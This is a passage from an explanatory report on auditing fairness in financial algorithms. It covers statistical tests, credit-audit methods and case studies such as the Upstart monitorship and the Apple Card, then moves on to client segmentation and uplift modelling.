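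Even with data on all 1,060 applicants, the auditor needs an interval to judge how the system is likely to treat similar people in future. There is no sampling error if the question is only what happened to those applicants.

The interval does not account for the errors described earlier. If a fifth of labels were wrong at random, a sample of a million people would give a very precise estimate of 0.79 when the true ratio is 0.67. The interval also does not account for randomness in training. Two runs on the same data can produce models with different disparities, so Chhun and colleagues advise firms to retrain important models several times and report the spread.

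When a test finds no significant gap, they also ask firms to state the smallest gap the test could have detected. If 75% of 1,000 applicants from group A are approved and group B has 60 applicants, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 17 percentage points. An AIR of 0.80 corresponds to a gap of 15 points, which the test would miss about three times in ten.

### Intersecting groups and repeated tests

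Small samples become more common when an auditor looks at combinations of characteristics. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of four groups and approves 70 from young men, 50 from young women, 60 from older men and 80 from older women. The lender approves 65% of both men and women. It approves 60% of young people and 70% of older people, for an AIR of 0.86. Neither comparison would raise concern, but young women's approval rate is only 0.63 times that of older women.

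Chhun and colleagues found that firms in their workshops looked almost exclusively at one characteristic at a time. The researchers consider it feasible for most firms to analyse combinations, because firms hold data on so few protected characteristics. But the groups can still quickly become small. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40 combinations. If a lender has 2,000 applicants and one ethnic group makes up 5% of them, each combination of sex and age within that group contains about 12 people on average.

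Some auditors require at least 30 people per group, but Chhun and colleagues point out that this number guarantees nothing. The right minimum depends on how large a gap matters and how much outcomes vary. If a group is too small, an auditor can merge age bands or combine several years of data. Merging can hide the disparity the auditor is looking for, so the auditor should set out the reason for it before seeing the results.

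Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a model treats everyone equally and an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A lender that tests one measure every month has a 46% chance of a false alarm within a year. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of 20 tests uses a 0.25% level. The Holm procedure gives the same protection but detects more real gaps. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps it flags, which suits a first screening of many groups.

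Stricter tests miss more real disparities. With the Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, the smallest gap that the sample of 60 could reliably detect grows from about 17 to 23 percentage points. A firm could exploit this by adding irrelevant comparisons until nothing is significant. It is safer to name a few main comparisons before seeing the data and treat the rest as exploratory. Software can search for the combination of characteristics with the largest gap, but a search through enough groups will find one that looks badly treated by chance. The auditor therefore needs to confirm the result on new applicants.

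### Formal tests of a fairness measure

*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2022) proposes replacing rules of thumb such as the four-fifths rule with statistical tests. Each test checks whether the data contradict the hypothesis that a model meets a chosen fairness criterion. For independence, this is the chi-squared test. In the sample above, the lender approved 780 of 1,060 applicants overall, so equal approval rates would mean about 44 approvals in B instead of 30. The test squares the difference between actual and expected numbers, divides by the expected number, and adds up the results for approvals and refusals in both groups. The total is 18.2, far above the 3.84 needed to reject equal approval rates at the 5% level.

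The same calculation works for other criteria if the auditor first sorts people into classes. To test equal opportunity, the auditor compares the groups' approvals only among people who repaid. To test separation, the auditor also compares approvals among people who defaulted and adds the two results. To test sufficiency, the auditor compares repayment between groups within each score band. Hurlin and colleagues also test whether approval rates are equal across groups among applicants with similar finances.

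They applied the tests to 1,000 German consumer loans, 310 of them to women, using six types of model. When the models could use sex as an input, most combinations of model and criterion failed. Without it, most passed, but a neural network still failed the tests of approval rates, both overall and among similar applicants, with p-values of around 0.01. A decision tree passed at first, but it failed almost every test after the researchers changed the range of settings that the training procedure could search, although both versions followed normal industry practice.

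To find why a model fails the test, Hurlin and colleagues give every applicant the same value for one input, leave the model unchanged and repeat the test. If the model passes, that input is a candidate cause. For the failing decision tree, this method identified six inputs. Five, including credit history and savings, are normal in lending. The sixth, whether the applicant had a telephone, was only weakly related to sex or default, so a search for inputs that correlate strongly with sex would probably have missed it.

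A larger dataset of credit card customers in Taiwan had 8,575 people in its test set. Only two of the models failed the test of equal approval rates, and one of these also failed on equal opportunity. Because the sample is large, the paper attributes the passes to the weak link between sex and default in these data.

The German passes are less convincing. The researchers trained and tested those models on the same 1,000 loans to keep enough cases for the tests. Only 109 women and 191 men had defaulted, so a test on defaulters could easily miss a gap of 15 percentage points. Hurlin and colleagues call a model fair when a test does not reject fairness, but a test on a small sample may fail to detect unfairness. They acknowledge that some models passed several criteria that cannot all hold when repayment rates differ, and attribute this to sampling uncertainty. Those passes are therefore no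 evidence that the models met all the criteria at once. Both datasets also cover existing customers, so the tests leave out everyone the bank had refused.

### Statistical and practical significance

An auditor needs to check whether chance could explain a gap, using a significance test, and whether the gap is large, using a threshold such as 0.80. The easiest way to do both is to compare the whole confidence interval for the ratio between groups with 1 and with the threshold.

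| Approvals, B and A | AIR | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 60; 750 of 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.52–0.86 | A gap exists, but it may be on either side of 0.80 |
| 300 of 600; 750 of 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.61–0.73 | The ratio is below 0.80 |
| 42 of 60; 750 of 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.79–1.11 | No clear gap, but a ratio just under 0.80 remains possible |
| 374,000 of 500,000; 375,000 of 500,000 | 0.997 | 0.995–0.9996 | A gap exists, but it is very small |

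To show that it meets the four-fifths rule, a lender should have to show that the whole interval is above 0.80. Otherwise it could pass by testing very few people, as nearly happens in the third row. In the fourth row, the gap is statistically significant but far too small to breach any common threshold. Still, 1,000 more members of B would have been approved at A's rate, so the lender has a good reason to remove the gap if it can do so without giving up much.

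## Auditing credit decisions

An auditor can compare two groups' overall approval rates, their approval rates among applicants with similar finances, their borrowers' default rates, or the profit on their loans. These methods can give conflicting results for the same lender.

Suppose a lender uses a model without data on group membership to sort 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, into safe, middle and risky bands. It rejects the risky band and approves the other two, which contain 600 safe and 300 middle applicants from group A, and 300 safe and 400 middle applicants from group B. Because of a factor the lender does not record, group B's borrowers default more often than group A's in both approved bands. In the safe band, 6% of B's borrowers default and 4% of A's do, while in the middle band the rates are 12% for B and 10% for A. All loans last one year, and the lender recovers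 nothing from those that default. It charges everyone in a band the same interest rate, set so that the band as a whole returns 8% after defaults.

| Comparison | Group A | Group B | What it seems to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 90% | 70% | B does worse (AIR 0.78) |
| Approval rate by band (safe, middle, risky) | 100%, 100%, 0% | 100%, 100%, 0% | Equal treatment |
| Default rate of borrowers | 6.0% | 9.4% | The lender is lenient towards B |
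| Return on loans | 9.0% | 6.8% | B pays too little for its risk |

All of these figures are correct, so the auditor has to know what each comparison leaves out.

### Approval ratios and regressions

The adverse impact ratio (AIR) does not adjust for risk, so it cannot distinguish an unfair rule from a difference in applicants' ability to repay. It also depends on who applies. If a lender advertises to more people in group B who have weak credit records, its AIR can fall even if its rule stays the same and it lends to more members of B.

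A regression with controls compares applicants whose recorded finances are alike. Its main weakness is that it can omit variables that affect the lender's decisions. Suppose that, among applicants with the same credit score and income, a lender approves 80% of those with substantial savings and 40% of the rest. If 75% of group A and 50% of group B have substantial savings, the lender approves 70% of A and 60% of B. An auditor without data on savings finds an unexplained gap of 10 percentage points, even though the lender applied the same rule to everyone.

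Controlling for too many variables can hide a disparity. If a lender marks down applicants from certain colleges, an auditor who controls for college removes the disparity caused by that rule from the estimate. If a lender is fully automated, an auditor who controls for every input will always find equal treatment, because identical inputs produce identical decisions. Regressions are therefore more useful for auditing loan officers' discretion than for auditing a model.

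### Default rates and profit

Comparing default rates can be a misleading test for bias, although it seems to avoid the need for controls. The test assumes that if a lender demands more of group B, the members of B who get loans should default less often than other borrowers. But a group's average default rate depends mostly on borrowers far from the cut-off, whom the lender would approve under almost any standard. This problem is called inframarginality.

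Suppose applicants have a 2%, 6% or 9% risk of default. Group A has 900 applicants at 2%, 50 at 6% and 50 at 9%, while group B has 500, 300 and 200. A lender that accepts everyone has default rates of about 2.6% in A and 4.6% in B. If it refuses B's applicants at 9% but still accepts A's, the rate in B falls to 3.5%. B's borrowers still default more often than A's, so an auditor comparing default rates could conclude that the lender is lenient towards B when it is holding B to a stricter standard.

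A lender holds group B to a stricter standard than group A if the riskiest borrowers it approves have a 9% risk of default in A but only 6% in B. Identifying these marginal borrowers usually requires something like the differences between lenient and strict examiners in Dobbie and colleagues' study.

If the lender sets a price for each loan, the auditor can instead compare average returns across groups. The comparison is informative even if one group is riskier, because a lender that charges accurately for risk should earn its target return on risky and safe loans alike. In the opening example, everyone in the safe band pays 13.3%, but accurate prices would have been 12.5% for A and 14.9% for B, so loans to B earn less.

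The profit-based test can mislead, because profits may differ between groups if investors demand a higher return on riskier loans or if some borrowers shop around more than others. The test also misses unfair refusals. A lender that turned away half of group B at random and priced the other half's loans correctly would pass. And if every borrower pays the same rate, inframarginality affects average profit just as it affects default rates.

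### Causal decomposition

A fifth method tries to separate the part of a gap that comes from applicants' finances from the part that would remain if their finances were equal. *Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) applies it to 89,465 home-purchase loan applications from Black and White borrowers in New York State in 2022.

The direct effect is how much more often lenders would deny Black applicants than White applicants if both groups had the mix of debts, incomes, loan-to-value ratios and credit scores found among White applicants in similar neighbourhoods. The indirect effect is how much Black applicants' denial rate would rise if their finances changed from that mix to their own. The method estimated that, of a 7.9-percentage-point gap in denial rates, about 1.9 points were direct (95% interval 0.1 to 3.6) and about 6.1 were indirect.

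This division is causal only under the strong assumption that, among people in similar neighbourhoods, no unmeasured factor is linked to race and also affects finances or the decision. Rajamanickam argues that the method remains valid when unmeasured factors affect both finances and the decision. But the calculation still compares denials among people with the same recorded finances, so missing data on savings would distort it much as they would distort a regression.

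The public data omit credit scores, so Rajamanickam inferred them from the interest rate on approved loans and the stated reason for each denial. Both result from the lender's decision, so controlling for the inferred scores can hide or create part of the effect. The 1.9 points are therefore better read as an unexplained gap than as what the paper calls a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination.

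### A profit-based audit of a lending platform

In the June 2026 version of their audit, Coots and colleagues applied the profit-based test to 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large US fintech platform made in 2019. They added up the payments on each group's loans and calculated the internal rate of return, the yearly discount rate at which the payments' present value equals the amount lent. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%.

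Relative to their risk, men and Black borrowers paid too little for their loans and women paid too much. Men defaulted more often than women (11.8% against 10.5%), but their average annual percentage rate (APR), the yearly cost of the loan, was almost the same (19.7% against 19.6%). Black borrowers defaulted at a rate of 13.4% and paid an average APR of 20.2%, while White borrowers defaulted at 10.7% and paid 19.4%.

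The researchers did not have the platform's risk model, so they reconstructed one. They trained a model made of many decision trees to predict default without using race or sex, and tested it only on loans left out of the training. Its predictions matched the observed default rates for White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers and for men. It clearly underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default and slightly overestimated women's.

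The platform's actual model might not share these errors. To check, the researchers used the APR as a stand-in for the platform's own risk estimate, since a higher estimate should lead to a higher rate. At any given APR, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. This is evidence that miscalibration is the cause. An outside auditor can repeat the check without access to a lender's model.

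Two other explanations for the gaps in return fit less well. One is that the platform set higher target returns for riskier loans, but that should have made loans to men and Black borrowers more profitable, because both groups defaulted more. The other is that those borrowers may have been better at turning down expensive offers. But the gaps looked much the same when the researchers used later application data to simulate every approved applicant taking the first loan they asked for.

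Coots and colleagues then trained a second model that included estimated race and sex. Its predictions matched observed default rates in every group, but its AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, so a test of overall accuracy would hardly have shown the difference. In a simulation, using this model would lower approval rates by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and 0.5 points for men, and raise them by about 1.5 points for women and 1 point for other racial groups. Average APRs would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men.

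US lenders may not use such a model, because that would be disparate treatment. The researchers argue that price gaps unrelated to risk could also be an unlawful disparate impact under ECOA. Federal rules no longer recognise disparate impact under that law, but courts may still accept the theory. A lender could look for a permitted input that accounts for the difference, such as access to financial help from relatives, but nobody has shown which input would work or whether lenders could collect it.

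The audit covers a single lender and loans from 2019. It relies on BISG and similar methods to estimate group membership, and had no estimate of race for 14.6% of borrowers or of sex for 17.0%. Most importantly, it tests only prices. Borrowers who go on to default also may not benefit from a price that is low for their risk.

### The Apple Card and women's credit scores

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the Apple Card, issued by Goldman Sachs, was 20 times as high as his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

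The regulator ran regressions on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no evidence of disparate treatment or disparate impact. It also asked the bank to explain its decisions about the people who had complained. In each case the bank identified lawful factors such as credit score, income, debts or missed payments. Spouses who shared bank accounts often had different credit files, for instance because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

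The regulator did criticise the bank's customer service. New cardholders had to wait six months to appeal their credit limit. Many never learned the reasons for it, because federal law requires lenders to explain denials but not the terms of an approval.

The regression shows that the bank treated similar credit records alike, but not whether those records understate women's ability to repay. If couples more often put a mortgage in the husband's name, wives will have less credit history, and a bank that never considers sex will still offer them less credit. The regulator concluded that credit scoring and fair-lending law both need strengthening.

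Research by Zilong Liu and Hongyan Liang of the University of Illinois suggests that credit scores can be too low for women. *New research reveals widespread bias, inefficiency in credit scoring and mortgage lending* (Bennett, 2025) describes their study of subprime borrowers, who have weak credit records. Women's scores were 6 to 8 points lower than those of men with similar payment histories, debts and lengths of credit history. At the same score, women defaulted as often as men or less often. This is consistent with the overestimation of women's risk on the fintech platform. Apple Card applicants may differ from subprime borrowers, so the finding does not overturn New York's, but an auditor who treats the credit score as a neutral control can miss this kind of bias.

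### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart runs a lending platform whose model uses unusual data, including applicants' education. In 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, argued that lenders using such data charged graduates of historically Black colleges more than similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this but reached an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model.

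Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) compared approval rates without controlling for creditworthiness. It explains that even a legitimate criterion may have a less discriminatory alternative, so controlling for it at the start could end the inquiry too soon. The monitor investigated further if a group's approval rate was less than 90% of the comparison group's (an adverse impact ratio below 0.90), which is stricter than the four-fifths rule, or if the group's average APR was more than 0.30 standard deviations higher.

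Black applicants' AIR was below 0.90 in both the 2021 and 2022 data. Black, Hispanic and female applicants also faced some disparities in APR, but these stayed under the monitor's threshold. That threshold is generous, because if APRs have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, a group can pay 1.8 points more without triggering further review.

The monitor also looked for inputs that predicted repayment largely because they revealed a protected characteristic. It found none, though some inputs were good at identifying people aged 62 or over. It could not test combinations of inputs that the model forms internally, so the result does not rule out proxies.

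The monitor then searched for alternative models and focused on two. It measured accuracy on Upstart's own error scale, where lower numbers are better. The current model's average on that scale had a standard error of about 10 points.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Effect on approval gaps | Narrower for Black and Hispanic applicants | AIR of at least 0.90 for every group |
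| Accepted loans | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The profit figures depend on the current model's predictions being exactly right. The monitor doubted that they were, because the model seemed to overpredict default. Model 2 identified likely defaulters as well as the current model did. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished.

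Upstart and its monitor, Relman Colfax, never agreed on how much accuracy an alternative model may lose, according to the monitor's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). Upstart compares the current and alternative models on the same batches of loans. This cancels out chance variation that affects both models, so it can detect a very small loss. The monitor instead asked whether the alternative's error fell within the range that the current model might produce on new data. Upstart replied that its business depends on accuracy, because lenders and investors will take their money elsewhere if loans underperform.

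One experiment supports the monitor. A simplified version of the model and a less discriminatory alternative were both trained on older loans. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the simplified model's on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on later loans. However, the monitor had used the later loans to decide which inputs to remove, which may have made the alternative look better than it was.

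Developers train a model to do as well as possible on a chosen measure, so most alternative models will do slightly worse on it. A lender that accepts no measurable loss in performance will therefore rarely adopt an alternative, however thoroughly it searches. Upstart did adopt most of the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold. The monitor did not examine marketing or loan servicing, and drew no conclusion about whether Upstart had complied with the law.

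### Supervisors' examinations and the Earnest settlement

Bank supervisors can test a lender's model directly. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) describes examinations of credit card and car lenders. At the card lenders, Black and Hispanic applicants had worse approval and pricing outcomes than White applicants, and the scoring models contributed to some of the gaps. Examiners then used freely available software to build alternative models with the same credit strategy, type of algorithm and configuration settings. They found alternatives to most of the models they reviewed that appeared to reduce disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well.

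Some of the car lenders' models had more than 1,000 inputs, and the lenders had no adequate process for reviewing them for fair-lending risk. They kept any input that seemed to add accuracy, without checking how much it added, even if they had identified it in their own analysis as a strong predictor of a protected characteristic. They also had not verified that the reasons they gave applicants for refusing them credit were the real ones.

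The Bureau told the lenders to search for alternatives and document their business needs. It did not name the lenders or give the size of any disparity, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the problems were. The instruction to search for alternatives relied on the effects test, which the Bureau removed from its rules in 2026.

States can still act under their own laws. In July 2025 Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, according to the Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The state alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be penalised in approvals and loan terms. It also alleged that Earnest automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration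 status, trained models on loan officers' arbitrary decisions and never tested the models for disparate impact.

Earnest agreed to stop using the college default rate and the immigration rule, and to report regularly on its compliance. It denied the allegations when it settled (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC*, 2025), so no court has tested the state's evidence. Upstart also used data on colleges, but its monitor found no close proxy for race. The two cases are compatible because an input can predict default for reasons unrelated to race and still affect one group more.

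### Human and algorithmic mortgage decisions

A study by Bartlett, Morse, Stanton and Wallace compared in-person mortgage lenders with those that use algorithms. In-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable non-minority applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. The researchers estimated that between 0.74 and 1.3 million more minority applicants would have received loans from 2009 to 2015 if loan officers had not discriminated. But minority borrowers still paid more when an algorithm made the decision, according to the title of the NBER's summary, *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*.

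Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion about human lenders in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending*. They object that Bartlett and co-authors' estimates of denial gaps do not account for credit scores and other key factors. Their own data, which lenders report confidentially to the government, include these factors.

The 2024 working paper by Bhutta and colleagues covers nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders denied about 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants, a gap of 9 percentage points when calculated from the unrounded rates. Most lenders also ran applications through underwriting software from government-backed mortgage programmes, which does not use race or neighbourhood. Following the software's recommendations alone would also have produced a gap of about 9 points, so removing human discretion would have done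 little to narrow the overall gap.

The gap fell to 4.3 points when the researchers compared applicants with the same software recommendation. It fell to 2 points when they also controlled for credit score, debt payments relative to income, loan size relative to home value and other factors. The remaining gap for Hispanic applicants was 1 point. A similarly detailed study of the early 1990s had found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

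The researchers used the software to check whether omitted variables explained the remaining gap. Among applicants with the same recorded finances, it was 1.5 percentage points less likely to recommend Black applicants than White ones. Since the software does not consider race, they concluded that it was responding to risk factors missing from their data, such as cash reserves. Lenders with stricter standards for White applicants had larger unexplained gaps, and the least strict lenders had almost none. This pattern fits the omitted-variable explanation, but that explanation assumes that the software's additional inputs measure risk and are not proxies for race.

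Bhutta and colleagues found no clear sign that fintech lenders had smaller unexplained gaps. They also found that approved minority borrowers received worse service, which an audit of denials would miss. Many lenders set stricter standards than the software, even when the government bears most of the credit risk. These standards may be neutral in form but still exclude more minority applicants than necessary.

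*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (Lewis-Faupel and Tenev, 2024) also used almost all US mortgage applications, with added data on creditworthiness, and found that gaps in approval and pricing shrank after controls but remained economically meaningful. The disagreement is partly about what counts as small. A 2-point gap is small compared with the original 9-point gap, but it is a quarter of the White denial rate.

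Liu and Liang compared types of lender using mortgage data for 2018 to 2023. Bennett reports that fintech lenders had narrower denial gaps than large banks but charged approved minority borrowers more. An algorithmic lender can therefore look fairer than a bank on approvals but less fair on price. Bennett also reports that credit unions had the lowest rates overall but the largest extra charges for minority borrowers.

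### Why the findings point in different directions

The Upstart monitor compared approvals among all applicants, regardless of risk, and found that Black applicants did worse. In their platform audit, Coots and colleagues compared prices with repayment among people who took a loan, and found that Black borrowers received favourable prices. Both findings can be true of the same lender, as they are of group B in the opening example. Correcting the platform's risk estimates would have equalised profit but lowered Black applicants' approval rate, worsening the AIR.

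Findings about women differ mostly because the studies used different benchmarks. New York regulators took applicants' credit records as given and found equal treatment. The studies that compared predictions with later defaults found that the predictions overestimated women's risk. In mortgages, the results depend heavily on whether the data include credit scores. Human mortgage decisions also leave more room for disparate treatment than decisions by a model that never receives applicants' race.

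Group averages can also hide errors about individuals. If a group's credit scores are noisy, as Blattner and Nelson found for minority applicants, a lender may undercharge the group on average and still reject many members who would repay. An auditor with enough data should therefore check approvals, prices and calibration separately, because a good result on one is weak evidence about the others. The auditor should use regression mainly where staff can override the model.

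| Audit | Data | Method | Finding | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coots and colleagues | 79,251 personal loans from one platform | Profit per group; reconstructed risk model | Prices too low for Black borrowers and men, too high for women | Refusals; groups inferred |
| New York State Department of Financial Services | Nearly 400,000 Apple Card applicants | Regression with controls | No unlawful discrimination against women | Bias in the credit records themselves |
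| Bennett, on Liu and Liang | Subprime borrowers | Default at the same credit score | Scores too low for women | Other borrowers; lenders' decisions |
| Relman Colfax | Upstart applicants, 2021–2022 | Approval ratios; search for alternatives | Black AIR below 0.90; a workable alternative probably existed | Combined proxies; marketing and servicing |
| CFPB | Card and car lenders' models | Examination and alternative models | Disparities, and alternatives for most card models reviewed | Lenders and effect sizes undisclosed |
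| Massachusetts Attorney General's Office | Earnest's student lending | Legal investigation | Alleged disparate impact from college default rates | Allegations never tested in court |
| NBER, on Bartlett and co-authors | US mortgages, 2009–2015 | Comparison of similar applicants | Rejection gap at in-person lenders, none at algorithmic ones | Credit scores missing from denial estimates |
| Bhutta and colleagues | Nearly 9 million mortgage applications | Regression, with software as a check | Unexplained denial gaps of 1 to 2 points | Disparate impact of the criteria |
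| Lewis-Faupel and Tenev | Almost all US mortgage applications | Regression with controls | Smaller but meaningful gaps remain | Factors missing from the data |
| Rajamanickam | 89,465 New York mortgage applications | Causal decomposition | 1.9 points direct, 6.1 through finances | Credit scores inferred from the decisions |

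## Auditing client segments, offers and service levels

Audits of lending usually start with applications, but banks also sort customers before and after they apply. They decide who receives an offer, who gets a named adviser, how long people wait on the phone and whose account to block. Firms hold most of the data on these decisions and have little reason to publish it, so there is less public evidence about them than about loans.

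### How firms sort clients

One method is clustering, which groups clients by similarity without predicting anything. The bank describes each client with numbers such as balance, card payments per month and app logins. In k-means, a common version, software places a chosen number of centre points among the clients and assigns each client to the nearest one. It then moves each point to the average of its clients and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Staff then decide what each group should receive. If app logins vary much more than the other inputs, they dominate the result, and the clusters may separate young clients from old ones even though the bank never used age.

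The other common method is a value score. A model predicts, for example, how much revenue each client will bring in next year, and the bank ranks clients by that prediction and divides them into tiers. Suppose clients in the top tier wait 2 minutes on the phone and everyone else waits 20. If half of group A and a quarter of group B are in the top tier, the average wait is 11 minutes for A and 15.5 for B.

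Segmentation is not a fault in itself. Chhun and colleagues note that EU rules require insurers to identify a target market for each product and segment their customers, so that they sell fewer unsuitable policies. They read discrimination law as targeting segmentation that gives people worse terms based on personal criteria with no direct link to risk.

### What an audit of approvals leaves out

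Suppose a bank has 10,000 customers in each of two groups, A and B, and lends only to people it invites. Its marketing model invites 3,000 customers from A and 1,000 from B. In each group, a fifth of those invited apply, and the bank approves 80% of applicants. The adverse impact ratio (AIR) for approvals is therefore 1.00. But 480 members of A and 160 of B get loans, so the ratio calculated over all customers is 0.33.

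A stricter marketing model can even improve the approval figures. If the bank invites only the strongest customers in B and so approves 90% of those who apply, the AIR rises to 1.13, even though B still receives far fewer loans. An auditor needs a list of everyone the model scored, including people the bank never contacted, and should compare the groups at each stage from invitation to approval.

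Loan default is usually the wrong outcome to use when auditing these decisions. It measures whether a borrower repaid, and many of these clients are not borrowing. Repayment history is also a poor guide to who would benefit from a service, since an adviser may greatly help a client who is struggling with debt and do nothing for one who has never missed a payment. The right comparison depends on what the bank is offering or withdrawing.

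| Decision | What to compare between groups | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Offer or adviser place | Share selected; share selected among those who would benefit | Everyone the model scored; an estimate of benefit |
| Service level | Waiting time and result for the same request | Service records |
| Price | Price among clients who cost the same to serve | Expected losses and running costs |
| Account restriction | Share of innocent clients restricted; time until access returns | Results of reviews and appeals |

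### Who gets an adviser

Suppose a bank has 2,000 adviser places for 6,000 clients in group A and 4,000 in group B. It can rank clients by predicted revenue or by how much an adviser would probably help them. In group A, 2,400 clients would benefit substantially from an adviser, as would 1,400 in group B.

| | Ranking by predicted revenue | Ranking by estimated benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Places, A / B | 1,500 / 500 | 1,300 / 700 |
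| Share selected, A / B | 25% / 12.5% | 21.7% / 17.5% |
| AIR | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Selected clients who would benefit, A / B | 900 / 300 | 1,040 / 560 |
| Share selected among those who would benefit, A / B | 37.5% / 21.4% | 43.3% / 40% |
| Yearly revenue from selected clients | $2.4 million | $2.0 million |

Ranking by benefit helps 400 more people and nearly closes the gap among those who would benefit. It costs the bank $400,000 a year, or $1,000 for each additional person helped.

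The revenue ranking has a reasonable commercial case. Advisers are expensive, and a service that does not pay for itself may close, leaving every client without an adviser. Clients with more money may also have more complicated affairs. Finally, the bank can read revenue from its accounts, whereas it can only estimate benefit.

But predicted revenue is a poor guide even to profit, because it includes revenue that a client would bring in without an adviser. Assigning an adviser to a wealthy client who would have kept her portfolio at the bank anyway adds nothing. An auditor should therefore ask the bank to test a third ranking, by the revenue an adviser would add, which might be more profitable than the first and have a smaller disparity.

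### How uncertain the benefit is

Uplift modelling estimates how much an offer changes a customer's chance of buying. *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (Kadıoğlu and Michalský, 2024) describes four types of customer. Some buy with or without the offer, some never buy, some buy unless they get the offer, and some, the "persuadables", buy only if they get it. A firm can train one model on people who received an earlier offer and another on people who did not, then subtract the second model's prediction from the first's. If an offer would raise one customer's chance of buying from 25% to 30% and another's from 2% to 12%, the firm should make the offer to the second, although she is less likely to buy.

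Firms usually apply the method to purchases, which benefit the firm but may not benefit the customer. When the product is an expensive loan, the persuadable customers are those marketing can harm most. A bank that wants to rank clients by how much they benefit has to choose another outcome, such as lower fees or adequate emergency savings a year later.

Nobody can observe the same customer both with and without an offer, so the offer's true benefit to that customer is never known. Of the six common fairness measures that Kadıoğlu and Michalský review, only the ratio and the difference of selection rates don't require it. To calculate the other four, they estimate the benefit after the campaign by predicting the outcome that wasn't observed. For a customer who received the offer, they subtract the predicted result without the offer from the observed result. For everyone else, they subtract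 the observed result from the predicted result with the offer. They then rank the customers again by this estimate and treat those at the top as the people the firm should have selected.

Kadıoğlu and Michalský demonstrate this method on public data about 17,000 Starbucks customers, and acknowledge that the model's errors carry over into the predicted half of the results. This is a serious weakness in an audit, much like using a lender's own model to guess whether refused applicants would have repaid. If the model underestimates the benefit to group B, the filled-in results will probably underestimate it too. They also treat a difference of up to 20 percentage points between groups as acceptable, which is too wide for most campaigns. An offer that reached 15% of group A and nobody in group B would pass, although it would fail a test based on the ratio of the two rates.

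A lottery among borderline clients gives better evidence. Suppose the adviser bank takes 400 of them, 240 from A and 160 from B, and assigns an adviser to a random half of each group. A year later, 45% of those with an adviser have adequate savings, compared with 35% of the rest. The benefit is 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 20. For group B alone, the margin of error is about plus or minus 15 points, so the bank cannot tell whether B's borderline clients benefit more or less than A's.

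Small errors in the estimates can change the AIR substantially. If they moved 100 of the 2,000 places from B to A, the AIR would fall from 0.81 to 0.64, and if they moved 100 from A to B, it would rise to 1.00. A bank that ranks by benefit should report this range along with the single figure.

### The Veritas marketing case

The Monetary Authority of Singapore set up a consortium called Veritas to turn its fairness principles into a practical audit. The first phase covered credit scoring and customer marketing, according to *Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas*, a presentation by one of the authority's officials (Li, 2021). HSBC led the marketing case (HSBC, 2021).

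The method has five parts. The bank describes the system's aims and context, examines its data and models for unintended bias, measures disadvantage, justifies any use of personal attributes and explains how it monitors the system. McCalman (2021), a member of the project team, says in *Assessing AI fairness in finance* that the bank answers 18 questions and an independent assessor judges the answers. The bank chooses its own fairness objective, preferably at the design stage, and the assessor checks whether the system meets it. A bank could therefore pass by choosing an easy objective. McCalman says that sharing parts of the assessment with regulators, customers or the public would let others criticise the choice.

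The marketing case simulated a campaign for unsecured personal loans. The team started from the principle that marketing is partly responsible for the harms and benefits that follow when it causes someone to take a product they would not otherwise have taken. Default therefore matters here as a harm the campaign may have caused. The team measured how far marketing raised the default rate above that of "walk-in" customers, who sought a loan unprompted, both overall and for groups at particular risk. Walk-in customers are an imperfect comparison because people who seek out a loan may differ from people who need persuading. A bank with real customers could instead withhold the campaign from a random sample of them.

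The case also covered foreign nationals, whose loan applications the bank had historically approved less often. According to a law firm's summary, *Fairness principles for artificial intelligence and data analytics* (Jamieson and Lai, 2021), the simulated system kept nationality as an input because removing it would have led to more rejections of foreign nationals. The study also considered a separate threshold for them. Using nationality in this way may be unlawful in other jurisdictions.

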